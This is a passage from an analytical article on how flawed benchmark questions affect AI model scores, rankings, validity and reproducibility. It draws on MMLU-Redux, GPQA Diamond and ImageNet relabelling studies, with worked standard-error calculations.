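Here *p* is the model's accuracy and *n* is the number of items. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points for A, with p = 0.92 and n = 940, and 1.0 for B. Losing 60 items makes the standard error only about 3% larger.

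If A and B had answered two separate sets of 940 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(0.88² + 0.98²), or 1.3 points. A's 2.0-point lead would then have a 95% margin of error of 2.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

But both models answered the same questions, so most of the luck in how hard the questions are affects both. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong can show a difference between them. The table shows an invented but plausible set of results.

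| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 820 | 45 | 865 |
| A wrong | 26 | 49 | 75 |
| Total | 846 | 94 | 940 |

If *x* is the number of items that only A got right and *y* the number that only B got right, the standard error of the difference is:

√(x + y − (x − y)² / n) / n

With x = 45 and y = 26, this is 0.9 points. The lead is still 2.0 points, but the margin of error falls to about 1.8, so chance is no longer a good explanation.

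This calculation needs each model's answer to each item, which most leaderboards don't show. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, the data page for the study by Truong and colleagues, gives results for 180 models on 21,905 items. Land and Bikel have put their models' individual answers in a public archive. With such data, anyone can recalculate the scores after excluding an item or correcting its answer key.

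### The changed rankings in MMLU-Redux

Gema and colleagues compared ten models on five of MMLU's worst subjects, first on all items and then only on the sound ones. They report large changes in rank. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first. In human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 0.91 to 0.43 and from fifth place to last.

GPT-4's fall can't be the result of removing flawed items. The human sexuality subject has 131 questions. Gema and colleagues reviewed 100 of them and found 83 sound. A score of 0.91 on all 131 means 119 right answers. At most 48 of these can be outside the 83 sound items, so GPT-4 must have answered at least 71 of the 83 correctly, or 86%. A score of 0.43 means only about 36. (If the first score covers just the 100 reviewed questions, the minimum is 74.)

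The same check finds five impossible entries among the fifty in the comparison.

| Subject | Model | All items | Sound items | Sound items right, as reported | What the first score allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sexuality | GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 36 of 83 | At least 71 |
| Human sexuality | Gemini 1.5 Pro (001) | 0.37 | 0.94 | 78 of 83 | At most 49 |
| Human sexuality | Gemini 1.5 Pro (preview) | 0.40 | 0.95 | 79 of 83 | At most 53 |
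| College chemistry | GPT-4 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 56 of 75 | At most 55 |
| College chemistry | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.76 | 57 of 75 | At most 53 |

The most likely explanation is that the two columns come from different runs of the models, though a calculation error is also possible. Gema and colleagues say they took the models' answers from a version of the HELM leaderboard released on 15 May 2024. But their comparison includes a Claude model dated 20 June 2024, so at least some of the scores must have come from another source.

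A safety filter that blocked answers about sex may explain why the two Gemini models scored so badly in this one subject in the first column. The *Fantastic Bugs* data include a Gemini 1.5 Pro run labelled "safety-block-none", which suggests that someone had to turn the filter off. Nobody seems to have confirmed this explanation, and it doesn't account for GPT-4's fall.

Llama's rise in virology is arithmetically possible but means little. Its starting rank is its place among all the models on the leaderboard, at least 56, while its final rank is its place among ten. Among those ten, it started eighth. Only 43 of the reviewed virology items were sound. Llama and three other models each got 40 of them right, three got 39, two got 38 and one got 37. The top and bottom models are therefore only three questions apart, and the standard error for a single model is nearly two questions.

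College chemistry allows the fairest comparison because it has exactly 100 questions and Gema and colleagues reviewed them all. Qwen2 72B led on the full set, with 65 right answers to Llama 3.1 405B's 60, but Llama led on the 75 sound items, with 57 to Qwen2's 51. If both columns come from the same run, Qwen2 matched the key on 14 of the 25 flawed items and Llama on only 3, which would be a real case of the reversal in the example. Since 21 of the flawed items had wrong keys, Qwen2 would have matched at least 10 wrong keys, about twice as many as blind guessing would produce. But the same column has two impossible entries, so it would be unwise to rely on this result.

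Scores on the two sets of items from one stored run would show how flawed items affect rankings. No one has published those scores yet, so the best evidence that flawed items change rankings comes from other work, such as *BenchMarker*, which found that removing badly written items shifted rankings by up to two places.

### Scores near 95% on GPQA Diamond

Flawed questions matter most when models score close to 100%, as they now do on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on 1 September, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

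GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 95.45% means nine wrong answers. The model in 17th place on the Vals AI list misses 15. The standard error at this level is about 1.5 points, or three questions, so the order of the leading models is mostly noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models, and GPQA Diamond meets that definition. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

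The score alone doesn't show whether the last nine questions are too hard or flawed. The table shows what accuracy on sound items would produce a score of 95.45%.

| Flawed items | If b = 0% | If b = 50% | If b = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 95.4% |
| 4% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| 8% | Impossible | 99.4% | 95.1% |

A model with this score may be nearly perfect on the sound questions, or it may still get one in twenty wrong.

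In a post on the NYU website, David Rein, who led the work on GPQA, wrote that the share of sound questions in Diamond is probably between 74% and 100%, and guessed that it is near the top of that range. The new scores support his guess. If 26% of the questions were flawed, even a model that got every sound question right would need to match the answer key on at least 82% of the flawed ones to score 95.45%. It could do that only if most of the flaws leave the intended answer easy to guess, or if it has memorised the answer key.

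Some flaws leave the answer easy to guess. Rein describes a quantum physics question with faulty wording and an incorrect coefficient. A physicist told him that the intended answer was still identifiable because only one option met the mathematical conditions.

Rein argues that a benchmark with many mistakes can still be useful. On this view, the share of sound questions is a ceiling, and scores below it can be read normally. Above it, models improve mainly by predicting question writers' mistakes. The rule is sensible if, as Rein assumes, models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the flawed ones. But memorisation violates that assumption. In the example with models A and B, the wrong model leads with a score of 88%, which is below the ceiling of 94%.

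### Removing the items that models miss

A team that wants to know how good a model scoring 95% really is might examine only the questions it misses. Suppose a model answers 189 of 198 questions correctly, and 4 of the 9 it misses and 6 of the 189 it gets right are flawed. The table shows its score after reviewers remove the questions they consider flawed.

| Items the reviewers read | If they make no mistakes | If they also reject one sound item in five |
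|---|---|---|
| Only the 9 misses | 189 / 194 = 97.4% | 189 / 193 = 97.9% |
| All 198 | 183 / 188 = 97.3% | 146 / 150 = 97.3% |

It hardly matters which questions reviewers check if the reviewers are perfect, but reviewers of very hard questions make mistakes. If they check every question, they wrongly reject those the model got right and those it got wrong in roughly equal proportion, so the score stays about the same. If they check only the questions the model got wrong, each wrongly rejected question raises the score, and rejecting all of them would raise it to 100%.

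The bias is greater when reviewers correct wrong keys than when they remove the items, because the model gains credit for correct answers that had been marked wrong and keeps credit for wrong answers that matched a wrong key.

The best measurements of this effect come from tests of image recognition. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. All 66 image classifiers missed the same 1,892 images. One relabelling found wrong labels on 61% of these, compared with 11.1% of all the validation images. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.5.

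Still, 39% of the images that every classifier missed had correct labels, so it would be a mistake to delete them all unread. (The share of sound items was even higher in *MMGist*.)

Guo also shows that the effect of correcting labels depends on how the corrected labels are used in scoring. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that one model failed to recognise however the researchers cropped them. On the half that comes from ImageNet, the best model scored 62.5%. Its score rose to 70.5% when Guo accepted the corrected labels as well as the old ones. On the images that had a corrected label, accepting only that label raised the score from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be chance. In that second comparison, the model gained credit for 26% of its former errors and lost credit for 13% of its former successes, because those answers had matched old labels for things that weren't in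 the picture.

The first method gives a gain of eight points and the second a gain of one. A rise in a model's score after cleaning means little unless readers know whether the model also lost credit for matching wrong keys. This also applies to the gains on *HLE-Verified*, though a model is less likely to match a wrong key by accident when most questions have no options.

The rankings changed less than the scores. When only the corrected labels were accepted, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.93, so about 96% of all pairs of models kept their order. The formula predicts this if most models have similar values of *b*. However, image classifiers may resemble one another more than language models do.

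### Effects on validity

Verification improves validity mainly by reducing the number of correct answers marked wrong. The size of this gain depends on how good the model is. If 6% of items are flawed and models are marked correct on 20% of those (*b* = 20%), flawed items cause 39% of the misses of a model that gets 92% of sound items right. For a model that gets 99% right, they cause 84%, so most of that model's misses are poor evidence of what it can't do.

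Verification can also make a test easier, which is a drawback if the test was meant to be hard. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified. A separate group of 36 models got 22% of them right, and about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. Guo then kept only the 444 images for which both relabellings agreed that the picture showed its labelled class and no other class on the list. The same 36 models got 44% of those right.

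The test therefore became easier but stayed hard. Part of the rise in scores must come from the choice of images, because Guo removed pictures with several objects as well as pictures with wrong labels. A picture with several objects can be correctly labeled and still be a fair test of what a model recognizes. Selection also raises scores on a question test when reviewers exclude any question that might make experts hesitate. These exclusions can also shrink whole subjects, as they did with the video scenes in GoldenSwag.

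Human review can work well even on a test built from a model's failures. For ImageNet-A, people selected the clear images from those a classifier got wrong. One annotator working for Guo checked 200 of these images and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 they could judge, about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole. They could not decide on the other 60, so the true rate in ImageNet-A could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. When Guo applied a similar filter to ImageNet without the human selection, 24% of the images that got through had wrong labels, though the comparison is rough because the images differ.

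### Effects on reproducibility

Scores on GPQA Diamond were already easy to reproduce. Epoch AI ran eight models from different developers and compared the results with published scores. The differences ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. But the standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so Epoch AI could have missed an exaggeration of several points. Six of the seven self-reported developer scores were higher than Epoch AI's, by 1.4 points on average.

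Verification makes scores more reproducible mainly where the scoring was unclear. If a question states the unit and the rounding, or a fill-in-the-blank question has a full list of acceptable answers, two laboratories with different grading programs are more likely to reach the same score. Their agreement is not evidence that the answer keys are right.

Verdicts on individual items are harder to reproduce. The two relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. But one marks 11.1% of the original labels as wrong and the other 15.7%, so chance alone would produce about 77% agreement, and Cohen's kappa is only about 0.4. Different methods explain some of the disagreement. In one project, people marked every object they noticed, and in the other, they accepted or rejected suggestions from models. Two teams that verify the same benchmark under different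 rules should expect to publish noticeably different corrected versions.

Scores on each corrected version also can't be compared directly with older scores, and no simple conversion fixes this. In the example, removing the flawed items raises A's score by 4.3 points and B's by 1.8. Adding the average increase of about three points to each old score would leave A's too low and B's too high. The right adjustment depends on each model's *b*, which nobody knows without the model's answers to the flawed items.

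Leaderboards can list the original and revised versions of a test separately. Artificial Analysis does this for CritPt, a test of research-level physics, and its revision, CritPt v2. CritPt has 71 problems and v2 has 70, but v2 also lets models run code, so a higher score on v2 may well be due to something other than better questions.
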